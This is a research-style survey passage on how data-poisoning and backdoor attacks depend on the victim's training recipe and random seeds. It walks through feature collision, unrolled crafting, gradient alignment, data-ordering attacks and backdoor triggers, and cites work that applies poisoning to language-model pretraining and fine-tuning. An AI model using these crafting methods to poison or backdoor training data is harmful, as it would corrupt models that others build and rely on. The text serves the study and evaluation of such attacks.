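# How the victim's training settings and random seeds change the success of data poisoning

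## How poisoning works, and what the attacker does not control

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. The attacker adds examples to a training set, or alters existing ones, so that a model trained on the set misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. These added or altered examples are called poisons. "Victim" refers both to the party that trains on them and to the resulting model. Such attacks are possible because developers gather so much of their data from strangers. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, describe outsiders who leave corrupted files on the web for harvesting bots to collect, and others who send them directly to a spam filter or chatbot that learns from its users.

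In this setting, the attacker only supplies the poisoned data. The victim chooses the training settings, draws the random numbers and runs the training, so the attack's success depends on a computation that the attacker neither configures nor sees.

### Training by stochastic gradient descent

A neural network is a function $F(x,\theta)$ of an input $x$, say an image, and a long list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, the weights. A loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the network's output fits the correct label. Training means lowering the loss on the training examples, and nearly all deep networks do it by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The procedure starts from initial weights, usually random, and then repeats one small step many times:

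$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha_k\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(B_k;\theta_k)$$

Here $B_k$ is a minibatch, a small set of training examples. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ gives the direction in weight space in which the loss on that minibatch rises fastest, so the step goes the opposite way, and the learning rate $\alpha_k$ sets how far. Most programs shuffle the examples into a new random order before each epoch, which is one full pass through the training set. Many also augment the data by randomly cropping, shifting or mirroring each image every time it is used, so the network rarely gets exactly the same input twice.

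The victim also chooses an optimizer and regularization. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into steps, such as plain SGD, SGD with momentum or Adam. Regularization discourages the network from fitting the training set too closely, for instance by shrinking all weights a little at each step (weight decay). These choices, together with batch size, augmentation and number of epochs, make up the training recipe. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) used a typical recipe to train a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They trained with minibatches of 512 for 500 epochs, or roughly 49,000 steps, and a learning rate that climbed to 0.4 over three epochs and then decayed.

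### Poisoning as a two-level problem

In the crafting stage, the attacker computes the poisons using a surrogate, a model they train or download to stand in for the victim's. The victim later trains a new model on a mixture of clean and poisoned data, and that model's behaviour determines whether the attack succeeds. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with evasion attacks, which alter an input to fool a model that is already trained. An evasion attacker may not know where the model's boundary between classes lies, but that boundary is fixed. In a poisoning attack, the victim's training sets the boundary after the attacker has finished, and its position depends partly on the poisons.

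Researchers write the attacker's task as a two-level, or bilevel, optimization problem. In the version of Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, the attacker wants a target image $x^t$ to receive a false label $y^{\text{adv}}$ and may add a perturbation $\Delta_i$ to each of $P$ training images out of $N$:

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,\theta(\Delta)),y^{\text{adv}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta(\Delta)\in\arg\min_\theta\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

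The set $\mathcal{C}$ keeps the changes small (for example, at most 8 or 16 per pixel on a scale of 255) and confines them to the $P$ poisons. In the outer problem, on the left, the attacker tries to make the loss for the false label low. That loss depends on the weights $\theta(\Delta)$, which come from the inner problem, the victim's training. The target never appears in the training set, so the attacker can influence how the model classifies it only through the poisons' effect on the weights.

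This notation includes neither the training recipe nor the seed. The inner line only requires the victim's weights to minimize the training loss. For a linear model with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, that is nearly a full description, since any competent run ends at the bottom. A deep network has many weight vectors that fit the training set about equally well but give different predictions on other inputs. Which of them a victim reaches depends on how it trains and on chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained one network design 60,000 times on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. One test image got its correct label in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%.

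Writing both in takes one more symbol. Let $A_r(D_\Delta,s)$ stand for the weights that come out when the victim trains on the poisoned set $D_\Delta$ with recipe $r$ and seed $s$. The seed fixes the random draws of the run. The attacker, who knows neither, can at best aim for a low average:

$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t,A_r(D_\Delta,s)),y^{\text{adv}}\big)\Big]$$

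The average over $s$ covers the ordinary randomness of training, and the average over $r$ reflects the attacker's guesses about what the victim will do. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) describes the average over $s$ in words, explaining that against an unknown victim that trains from scratch, the objective becomes an expectation over initial weights and the random path of SGD.

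Even for a single training recipe and seed, solving the attacker's problem exactly would mean differentiating through tens of thousands of training steps. Attackers have mostly used shortcuts instead, each of which relies on different assumptions about the victim.

### Feature collision

The oldest of the shortcuts for deep networks leaves training out altogether. Write $f(x)$ for the features of an image, the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, from which the last layer reads off the class. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start from a base image $b$ that belongs to the class they want the target to fall into, and solve

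$$p=\arg\min_x\ \|f(x)-f(x^t)\|_2^2+\beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

The first term moves the poison $p$ very close to the target in feature space. The second term keeps it looking like the base image, so a human labeller gives it the base label. A victim that learns to put the poison in the base class will then tend to put the target there too, because their features are so similar.

The attacker assumes that the victim's network computes the same features as the surrogate and that training doesn't change them. When this holds, the attack is nearly deterministic. Shafahi and colleagues took a published image network, froze every layer but the last, and retrained that layer from random weights to tell dogs from fish. A single poison succeeded against each of 1,099 targets. The last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), and its loss was convex, so training was certain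 to fit the poison whatever the initial weights were.

When all layers were allowed to train, starting from pretrained weights, a single poison no longer worked. Training changed the early layers so that the poison's features moved back among those of the base class, while the target's features did not. It took about 50 poisons, each with a faint 30% overlay of the target image, to reach a success rate of around 60%. The attack works even less well against victims that start from random weights, because the features it exploits do not exist yet. Huang and colleagues measured 0% success in this setting at every poison budget. Geiping and colleagues put the same objective into their own crafting framework and got 1.25% on an 18-layer network, though 52.5% on a six-layer one with larger perturbations.

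### Unrolling a few training steps

A closer approximation simulates a short stretch of the victim's training and differentiates through it. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ for the victim's loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ for the attacker's, Huang and colleagues take a surrogate's weights $\theta_0$ and compute two SGD steps on data that include the current poisons:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\Delta;\theta_0),\qquad\theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\Delta;\theta_1)$$

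$$\Delta\leftarrow\Delta-\eta\,\nabla_\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$$

The last line computes how a small change to the poisons now would alter the attacker's loss two steps later, and moves the poisons accordingly, at a crafting rate $\eta$. To simulate those steps, the attacker has to pick part of the training recipe, including a learning rate $\alpha$, a batch size and an optimizer. The crafting algorithm in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), which targets simpler models, similarly takes initial weights, a number of training steps and a learning rate as inputs to its gradient computation.

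Huang and colleagues simulate only two training steps. They argue that most of the useful gradient comes from the first few steps, and that a long simulation from one starting point would overfit the poisons to that particular run. They observed this overfitting in poisons crafted on a single surrogate, which worked on that network at that epoch but failed to steer freshly initialized ones. They therefore crafted poisons on many surrogates at different stages of training and reinitialized the surrogates regularly. This method achieved success rates of 40% to 90% on CIFAR-10 victims trained from scratch, with 1% of the training set poisoned.

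By 2025 it had become feasible to compute the exact gradient through an entire training run. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) do this by saving a small number of intermediate states and rerunning segments of training to recover the rest. The reruns must reproduce the original run exactly, so data order and augmentation have to stay the same within each gradient computation, and the resulting gradient is exact only for that seed. To account for this, their attack uses new initial weights and a new shuffle at every crafting step. The attack aims to lower overall accuracy, and replacing 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images cut test accuracy from 92% to 78%.

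The researchers obtained that figure on a victim network they had modified to make the gradients well behaved. On a standard version, the same poisons lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6%. The modifications were mostly to the architecture (pooling, the placement of normalization layers, the scale of the output), so the difference is little evidence about the training recipe itself. It does show that the attack's success still depends on the victim when the approximation is removed.

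### Gradient alignment

Geiping and colleagues avoid simulating any steps. If the attacker could insert the target image with its false label, ordinary training would do the rest, since every step on that example would lower the attacker's loss. The poisons can imitate this if their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient of the mislabelled target. The attacker holds the surrogate's weights $\theta$ constant and minimizes

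$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\big\langle\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\ g(\Delta,\theta)\big\rangle}{\|\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)\|\ \|g(\Delta,\theta)\|},\qquad g(\Delta,\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_i\big)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It uses only the angle between them because gradient magnitudes change enormously during training.

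According to the accompanying theorem, each of the victim's training steps also lowers the attacker's loss if the victim's gradient stays aligned with the attacker's at every step and each step size is small enough relative to the degree of alignment and the lengths of the two gradients. The proof therefore depends on the victim's learning rate. The researchers call alignment their strongest assumption because they optimize $\mathcal{B}$ at a single weight vector, while the victim passes through thousands of others. To support it, they report that on an 18-layer network, average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and was mostly negative on clean data.

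On that kind of network, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, gradient alignment succeeded in 90% of victim runs, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Geiping and colleagues put the compute gradient alignment needs to poison ImageNet, a set of over a million images, at under four GPU hours, where unrolling would have taken more than 500 GPU days. *Winter Soldier* (2025) has since applied the same objective to text for language model pretraining, using a relaxation that lets gradients pass through the discrete choice of words.

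### Kinds of attack, and how much chance each leaves

All the figures above except those of Engstrom and colleagues concern targeted poisoning, which is directed at one chosen, unaltered input. A backdoor makes the model misbehave on any input that carries a trigger, such as a sticker on a stop sign or a particular phrase. Availability poisoning is meant to make the model worse in general, and often involves altering most of the training set.

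Simple backdoor attacks require the least from the attacker, who adds the trigger to some training examples, gives them the desired label, and relies on the network to learn an easy pattern. Goldblum and colleagues call such attacks model-agnostic because they don't depend on a surrogate model. Much of the current work on poisoning language models uses attacks of this kind, including *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Availability attacks on language models can be equally simple. The poisons in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) are gibberish and English documents that switch to French, and they make the model worse at predicting clean text.

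The three kinds of attack are also measured over different numbers of inputs. An availability attack's result is an average over a whole test set, which varies little between runs. In Jordan's longest trainings, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs was only 0.15 percentage points, even though predictions on single images changed from run to run. A targeted attack's result depends on a single image. A backdoor's success rate is an average over many triggered inputs, which reduces the effect of differences between inputs but doesn't compensate for a run in which the network happened to learn the trigger badly.

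The victim's starting point also matters. Training from scratch begins with random weights, while fine-tuning adapts an already trained, often public, model to new data. If the victim retrains only the last layer, hardly any randomness is left. Summers and Dinneen changed a single initial weight of a linear model by the smallest amount the computer can represent, and the trained models still agreed on every test prediction. When they added one hidden layer, the models disagreed on some predictions.

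Fine-tuning all layers lies somewhere in between, and the evidence on where is mixed. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) finds that tiny perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, but that this sensitivity fades fast, which suggests that a pretrained model should follow a more predictable path. However, Summers and Dinneen kept every random draw the same for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the draws vary, and saw almost as much spread in final accuracy as when they varied from the start. The experiments differ, since draws that vary until the end give a run many more chances to diverge than one small early perturbation does. Pretraining also does not guarantee consistent results. Jordan found that fine-tuned copies of BERT-Large, a 2018 language model, differed in real quality from run to run, while copies of the smaller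 BERT-Base hardly did.

### Unknown settings and random draws

The two averages in the attacker's objective represent different kinds of uncertainty. The victim knows the training recipe, but the attacker usually does not. In Geiping and colleagues' threat model, the attacker knows the network architecture but nothing about the initialization, minibatches or augmentation. Goldblum and colleagues listed robustness to the victim's settings as an open problem after reruns had shown that published attacks did worse under settings other than their original ones.

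An attacker can learn some details of the victim's training from public information. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that developers of open language model datasets such as Olmo and FineWeb publish their exact sources and filtering tools, but leaves open how much an attacker could gain from that. An attacker can also guess most of the training setup when a victim fine-tunes a popular model with the default settings of a popular library.

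Neither the victim nor the attacker controls the effect of the random draws. A victim can set the seed, but cannot tell how it will affect a given target without training the model. A leaked seed would not help an attacker much, because predicting the outcome would also require reproducing the victim's data, software and arithmetic exactly. When Summers and Dinneen made the one-bit change to their 14-layer network, its accuracy after three epochs was 41%, compared with 31% for the unaltered run. Over 100 such runs, the final models varied nearly as much as models trained with entirely new random draws.

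Often even the victim cannot repeat a training run exactly. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding, and setting a seed does not fix the order. Summers and Dinneen could switch this effect off in the library they tested, but doing so reduced speed by about 15%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that runs on ordinary processors were identical, while on graphics processors the weights drifted apart within 100 steps, even with all other randomness held constant.

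Papers use the word "seed" for different random draws. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned fine-tuning of models such as Llama and Gemma, the seeds decide which examples go into the data sample, and a typical success rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points across them. This error reflects the choice of poisons and does not show how much the result would change if a victim trained twice on the same poisoned data.

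## Random seeds: poison success as a probability over training runs

A targeted attack on a single victim either works or fails. The victim trains a model, and the model gives the target image either the attacker's label or another one. The outcome depends on the poisons $\Delta$, the target $t$, the recipe $r$ and the seed $s$:

$$Y_r(\Delta,t,s)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the model with weights }A_r(D_\Delta,s)\text{ gives }x^t\text{ the label }y^{\text{adv}}\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

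If the victim trained again and again on the same poisoned data with the same recipe, drawing new random numbers each time, some runs would succeed and others would fail. The long-run share of successes is the success probability:

$$p_r(\Delta,t)=\Pr_s\big[Y_r(\Delta,t,s)=1\big]$$

The probability that poisoning succeeds reflects everything that differs between two runs of the same training recipe, including the GPU rounding differences that remain after the victim sets a seed. A real victim usually trains once, so the attack's success depends on a single run.

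Published success rates often mix four kinds of variation. Run variation is the difference between victims that train on the same poisons with the same recipe but different random draws. Recipe variation is the change in $p_r$ when the victim picks other settings. Target variation is the difference in $p_r$ between poisoning cases, since some images are harder to misclassify than others. Crafting variation appears when the attacker crafts for the same case again with new random draws and gets different poisons.

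Huang and colleagues, for example, usually attacked ten target images and trained six victims on each set of poisons, which gives 60 outcomes. Suppose 30 of them are successes. Five targets may have fallen every time and the other five never, or each target may have fallen in three of its six runs. The success rate is 50% either way, but the attacker's position is very different. In the first situation the attacker could rehearse on their own models and learn which targets are worth attacking. In the second, a rehearsal would reveal only that the odds are even. For a fixed recipe, with $p_i$ for the success probability of case $i$, the variance of a single outcome splits into a run part and a case part:

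$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]}_{\text{between runs}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_i(p_i)}_{\text{between cases}}$$

At an overall success rate of 50%, the total variance is always 0.25. All of it comes from the second term (differences between targets) if poisoning always succeeds on half the targets and never on the rest, and from the first term (differences between training runs) if every target has a 50% chance of being poisoned successfully in each run.

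Measurements suggest that the choice of target accounts for much of the variation in poisoning success. Huang and colleagues used poisoned frogs to attack each of the first 20 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set, with at least 12 victim models per airplane, and success varied greatly between airplanes. They concluded that success depends more on the particular image than on the pair of classes. Across all class pairs, they found trucks the hardest class to attack and frogs the easiest, but they tested only five targets per pair and two victims per target, so some of those differences may come from the choice of images.

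### Crafting again and training again

Huang and colleagues also ran the clearest test of crafting variation against run variation. They chose one bird as the target and perturbed 500 images of dogs, 1% of the training set, to make victims classify it as a dog. They crafted these poisons six times under the same settings with different random seeds, then trained 300 victims on each of the six sets, 1,800 in all. For every victim they recorded the adversarial margin of the bird. With $z_c$ for the network's raw score for class $c$, this is essentially

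$$m=\max_{c\neq y^{\text{adv}}}z_c-z_{y^{\text{adv}}}$$

The margin is below zero when "dog" gets the highest score. Unlike the yes-or-no outcome, the margin also shows how narrowly the attack succeeded or failed.

The six histograms of margins overlapped almost perfectly. Each was centred near zero, so about half of the victim models classified the bird as a dog.

If luck in crafting had mattered much, some histograms would have sat further to the left than others. Instead, nearly all the spread lay within each histogram, among victims that had trained on identical data. An attacker in this position would gain little by crafting several sets and keeping the best. A victim that trained a second time, on the other hand, would get the opposite outcome about half the time. (With 300 victims per set, a rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between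 the sets could have gone unnoticed.)

The experiment covers one bird, one pair of classes and one recipe. Using 24 surrogates averages out much of the randomness in crafting, and all six sets started from the same 500 dog images. An attacker who used a single surrogate, or chose new base images each time, might see more variation from crafting.

Changing the crafting method had more effect than changing its seed. In a second version of the experiment, Huang and colleagues crafted 5,000 poisons together but gave the victims only 500 of them, made from the same dog images as before. They repeated this six times, again with 300 victims per set. The histograms still overlapped, but they had shifted towards success. The researchers found this counterintuitive because the poisons had been optimized for a budget ten times larger than the one used. They suggest that the larger set makes the optimization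 easier, much as extra weights make a network easier to train.

### Why marginal attacks look fragile

The margin also explains why the same change to a recipe can ruin one attack and barely affect another. Suppose that over training runs the margin follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The success probability is then

$$p=\Pr(m<0)=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

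where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. An attack like the one on the bird has $\mu=0$ and succeeds in 50% of runs. Now let the victim change a setting in a way that moves the mean margin half a standard deviation against the attacker. Success falls to 31%. A stronger attack, with a mean two standard deviations below zero, starts at 97.7%, and the same shift takes it only to 93.3%.

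| Mean margin before the change, in standard deviations | Success before | Success after a shift of half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97.7% | 93.3% |
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 30.9% |
| +1 | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| +2 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

The setting shifts the margin by the same amount in every row, but the rows differ in how many runs lay close enough to zero to be pushed across it. For a small shift $\delta$, the loss in success is roughly $f(0)\,\delta$, where $f(0)$ is the density of the margin distribution at zero. With a normal distribution, that density is about seven times higher for an attack whose mean margin is zero than for one whose mean is two standard deviations away. Marginal attacks therefore look more fragile than strong ones, and the loss in success under a new recipe is a poor way to compare two attacks' robustness unless they started from similar success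 rates. The absolute loss can also understate the effect on very weak attacks. The attack in the last row loses less than two percentage points, but that is almost three quarters of its successes.

The same arithmetic applies to improvements. Over 100 victim runs, Huang and colleagues' attack succeeded 60% of the time with their normal procedure, which resets the surrogates to new random weights during crafting, and 51% of the time without the resets. In the normal model, this is a shift of just under a quarter of a standard deviation. The same shift would raise a 97.7% success rate to only about 98.7%, a change few experiments could detect. With 100 runs, some of the nine-point difference may be due to chance.

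A recipe can also change the spread of the margin without changing its mean. Noisier training widens the spread, which moves an attack's success rate toward 50%. If $\sigma$ doubles while $\mu$ stays fixed, a success rate of 97.7% falls to 84.1%, a rate of 2.3% rises to 15.9%, and a rate of 50% stays the same.

Real margins may not be normally distributed. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained models in 186 configurations with 100 seeds each and found that performance was often not normally distributed, especially in time series forecasting. They measured performance over whole test sets, so their result applies only by analogy to the margin of one image. If margins had long tails or fell into separate clusters, the numbers in the table would change, but the rule about the density at zero would still hold because it requires only that the distribution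 be smooth near zero.

### One image and many images

Without poisoning, most test images get the same label whatever the seed. Jordan trained networks that averaged 94.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and reproduces a proof that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as a single network is wrong, given a calibration property that such networks approximately have. At that accuracy, two networks would disagree on roughly one test image in 18. A poisoning attack that succeeds in about half of training runs makes the label of a normally stable image depend on the run. The bird in the crafting experiment is one such image, and its margin stayed above zero in all 72 unpoisoned models in a related experiment.

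A measurement over many images hides this kind of instability. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the probability, over runs, that the network misclassifies test image $i$. If the errors on different images are independent of one another, the variance of the error rate on $n$ images is

$$\operatorname{Var}_s(\text{error rate})=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

A single image with $\varepsilon=0.5$ has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, because its outcome is always 0 or 100%. The average over 10,000 such images would have a standard deviation of half a point. Averages over real test sets vary even less, because the outcomes for most images are nearly certain. For Jordan's longest training runs, which lasted 64 epochs, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149.

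Errors on different images were nearly independent in those runs. For the two images in the earlier example (correct in 36.2% and 60.7% of runs), independent errors would make both correct in 21.97% of runs, and the observed figure was 21.83%. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test set beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. If poisoned runs behave the same way, no seed is safe in general, and a run that resists an attack on one target is no more likely to resist an attack on another.

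Backdoors can break this independence, because all the triggered images rely on the same learned pattern. Suppose every triggered image has success probability $p$ and the outcomes of any two images have correlation $\rho$ across runs. The variance of the attack success rate is then

$$\operatorname{Var}_s(\text{success rate})=p(1-p)\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Testing more images shrinks the second term in the bracket but not the first. With $p=0.9$ and 10,000 images, independent outcomes give a standard deviation of 0.3 points. A correlation of 0.2 between outcomes raises it to about 13 points. Jordan saw a weaker correlation in networks trained for only four epochs. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, compared with the 0.22 expected from independent errors, so some of those networks really were better than others.

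How much a backdoor's success varies across seeds can depend on the attack. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with five seeds for each of four attacks, poisoning 5% of the data. BadNets stamps a small patch on the image, Blend overlays a faint second image, and BppAttack reduces the number of colour levels. For these three, the success rate varied by less than half a percentage point across seeds. The fourth attack, WaNet, bends the image slightly, and its success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%.

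Success could not vary by 36 points between runs if the outcomes on individual images were independent. In two of the five WaNet runs, the network had evidently learned the trigger less well, so the attack failed on many more images. Tajalli and colleagues note elsewhere that such inconspicuous triggers are hard for networks to learn when few training images carry them. A paper based on a single WaNet run could have reported either a near-perfect attack or one that fails on a third of images.

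The other three attacks may have been stable as much because they were strong as because they were backdoors. In the main experiments, each succeeded on at least 99.8% of triggered images at this poisoning rate, which leaves almost no room for variation. The seed check did not include weaker versions of the same attacks. With 0.3% of the data poisoned, Blend succeeded on 73.5% of triggered images on Imagenette, a small set of higher-resolution photographs, and BppAttack succeeded on 69.5% on CIFAR-10 with 2% poisoned. Both figures come from single training runs, as do two odd results for an attack called Adap-Patch, which succeeded on 92.2% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with 0.3% of the data poisoned but on only 30.1% with 5%. Without repeated runs, a reader cannot tell how much of that drop is due to the seed.

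Of the four attacks, only BadNets and Blend are pure data poisoning. WaNet and BppAttack assume an attacker who also controls the training process, so WaNet's large spread suggests that success can vary widely when a backdoor is hard to learn, but it does not directly measure the variation a poisoner would face. Changing the target class moved success by less than one point for every attack, so the attacker's choice of target seems to matter much less here than in targeted poisoning.

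### Initial weights and data order

A seed usually controls several random draws at once. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) varied two of these draws separately. Their victim was a small three-layer network trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s in the MNIST dataset, and the attacker wanted it to read 1s as 7s. The baseline attack relabelled randomly chosen images of the targeted digit, at a poisoning ratio of 0.5. The researchers repeated each setting four times.

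Accuracy on the 1s varied widely between runs when only the order of the batches changed, and also when only the initial weights changed. This accuracy is an average over all the 1s in the test set, so the trained models must have differed in how they classified the digit as a whole.

The strength of the attack probably contributed to these swings. If the ratio means the same as elsewhere in the work, there were half as many poisons as clean training examples. Since the clean set contains only two digits, the network would have seen about as many 1s labeled 7 as 1s labeled 1. With the labels so evenly balanced, small random differences could decide which label the network learned. Four repeats show that the swings exist but are too few to measure their size.

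Suya and colleagues then removed both sources of randomness to test their own attack. The attack starts from a model the attacker wants the victim to end up with. In each round, the attacker trains an intermediate model on the data so far, finds the example on which that model's loss most exceeds the desired model's, and adds it to the poisons. For neural networks, they chose only real images with wrong labels as poisons. They also trained on the whole dataset at every step, which eliminates batch order, and started each intermediate model from the same initial weights, because new weights in every round made the procedure unstable.

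When the attacker knew the victim's initial weights, the attack worked smoothly and beat label flipping by a large margin. Across ten seeds with initial weights unknown to the attacker, it was less effective and its results varied a lot, although it still outperformed label flipping. The researchers explain that some initial weights are already biased towards errors on the targeted digit, so fewer poisons are needed to make the network fail.

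Knowing the initial weights was so useful partly because they were the only random part of the training, whereas an ordinary victim also shuffles its data. For linear models with a convex loss, the outcome hardly depended on chance. In one set of four repeats, the estimated minimum number of poisons that could produce a given model was about 4,058, with a standard error of 1.4.

Pretrained weights can give the attacker much of the same advantage without full control over randomness. In a fine-tuning experiment, Huang and colleagues crafted poisons on the pretrained network that the victims started from. About 25 poisons among 50,000 training images were enough for 100% success. The attacker knew the starting weights, but those weights also already encoded useful features, so the experiment does not show how much each factor contributed.

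Studies on clean data conflict over which source of randomness matters most. Jordan reviews two earlier experiments in which initial weights mattered more than data order, one of them run at a learning rate below the best value, and a third in which data order mattered more. Summers and Dinneen found that varying any one source alone made models about equally diverse. They attribute this to the sensitivity to tiny changes that they saw in their one-bit experiment. Jordan reproduced that sensitivity but found that it depended on the length of training. If Summers and Dinneen's explanation is right, fixing one source of randomness will do little to stabilize an attack's outcome while another still varies.

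### How far data order can steer a model

Random shuffles show how much the order of training examples matters when it is left to chance. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) studies how much it could matter if an attacker chose the order. The attacker leaves the dataset untouched and tampers with the software or storage that delivers examples to the training program. This is a different threat from data poisoning, but it shows how data order alone can affect training.

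The reason order has any effect appears when one writes out $N$ steps of SGD from the starting weights $\theta_1$, with learning rate $\alpha$ and loss $\mathcal{L}_j$ on the $j$-th minibatch:

$$\theta_{N+1}=\theta_1-\alpha\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla\mathcal{L}_j(\theta_1)+\alpha^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla^2\mathcal{L}_j(\theta_1)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_k(\theta_1)+O(N^3\alpha^3)$$

The first sum is the same in any order, but the double sum depends on the order because it pairs each minibatch only with those that came before it. An earlier minibatch $k$ moves the weights, which changes the gradient that a later minibatch $j$ produces. This effect is tiny over a single step, but it can add up over the thousands of steps in training.

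Computing the best order from this formula would take a lot of computation, so the attacker instead trains a surrogate model on the victim's data during the first epoch. From then on, they rank examples by the surrogate's loss and deliver them in a sorted pattern, such as from low loss to high. On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network reached 90.5% test accuracy with normal shuffling. Rearranging whole minibatches, without changing their contents, lowered this to between 78% and 80%. When individual examples were moved between minibatches, the best accuracy was only about 26% to 31%, and the models reached it in the first epoch, before the attacker began reordering the data. In nearly all later epochs, they did little better than guessing.

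When Shumailov and colleagues interfered with only the tenth epoch of training, in the worst case the network had still not recovered 90 epochs later. But on a news classification task, rearranging whole minibatches changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Shumailov and colleagues also created backdoors without showing the network any triggered images. They computed the gradient that a batch of triggered images would produce, then searched for ordinary training images whose combined gradient came close to it. With a flag-like pattern covering the image, an attacker with access to the model got 91% of triggered test images classified as the chosen class, compared with over 99% for a conventional backdoor. Without that access, success was between 49% and 68%, depending on the batch size. A trigger made of white lines succeeded at most 34% of the time. This attack changes which examples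 appear as well as their order, since it may repeat some and leave out others. They also report that a few such batches could change the label of one randomly chosen image, which is the aim of targeted poisoning.

These results show that two orders of the same clean data can produce very different models, and that the difference can be large enough to make an attack succeed or fail. They don't measure the effect of an ordinary shuffle. A random order would almost never sort thousands of examples by loss, so normal differences between seeds are far smaller than the damage in these experiments.

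### Variation that remains after fixing the seed

Using the same seed for every run often does not remove this variation on graphics processors. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) describes an experiment that trained a 50-layer network 50 times with the same seed and 50 times with different seeds. The standard deviation of the scores with a fixed seed was 74% to 87% of the standard deviation with varying seeds, or about 55% to 76% in terms of variance (the square of the standard deviation). Run-to-run differences in the processor's calculations were therefore enough to produce most of the usual spread.

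Deterministic hardware would not remove that share of the variation, because the other random sources can still produce nearly the full spread. Coakley and Gundersen, reviewing earlier work, report that the effects of different random sources are not additive. This fits Summers and Dinneen's observation that differences in low-level software libraries can matter as much as an entirely new set of initial weights.

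Hardware and software effects change accuracy on small groups of inputs more than they change overall accuracy. Coakley and Gundersen cite measurements by Pham and colleagues in which these effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, but accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. A targeted attack depends on one image, an even smaller group, so it could succeed in one laboratory and fail in another even if both trained on the same poisoned files with the same recipe and seed.

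## What happened when published attacks were rerun with ordinary settings

Until about 2020, most research groups tested their poisoning attacks in their own setups. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt the original tests of four well-known attacks in one framework and then changed them piece by piece. All the victims were small image classifiers, some already outdated at the time.

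Each experiment consisted of 100 trials, and for each trial the researchers drew one of ten pretrained networks of the same type, a random target image, a random base class and random base images. The original feature collision experiments had only 30 trials each and the original convex polytope experiments 50, always on the same pretrained networks and mostly with a single pair of classes. The new sampling gives a fairer average, but each trial is a new poisoning case, so the results cannot separate variation between runs from variation between targets.

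### The four attacks in their original settings

The feature collision test followed one of the original setups. The attacker crafted 50 poisons on a variant of AlexNet (a 2012 network design) already trained on CIFAR-10. The victim then trained all layers of that same network for 20 more epochs on the same images, with the poisons among them.

Convex polytope, the attack of Zhu and colleagues, relaxes the demand that each poison collide with the target. It requires only that the target's features be a weighted average of the poisons' features:

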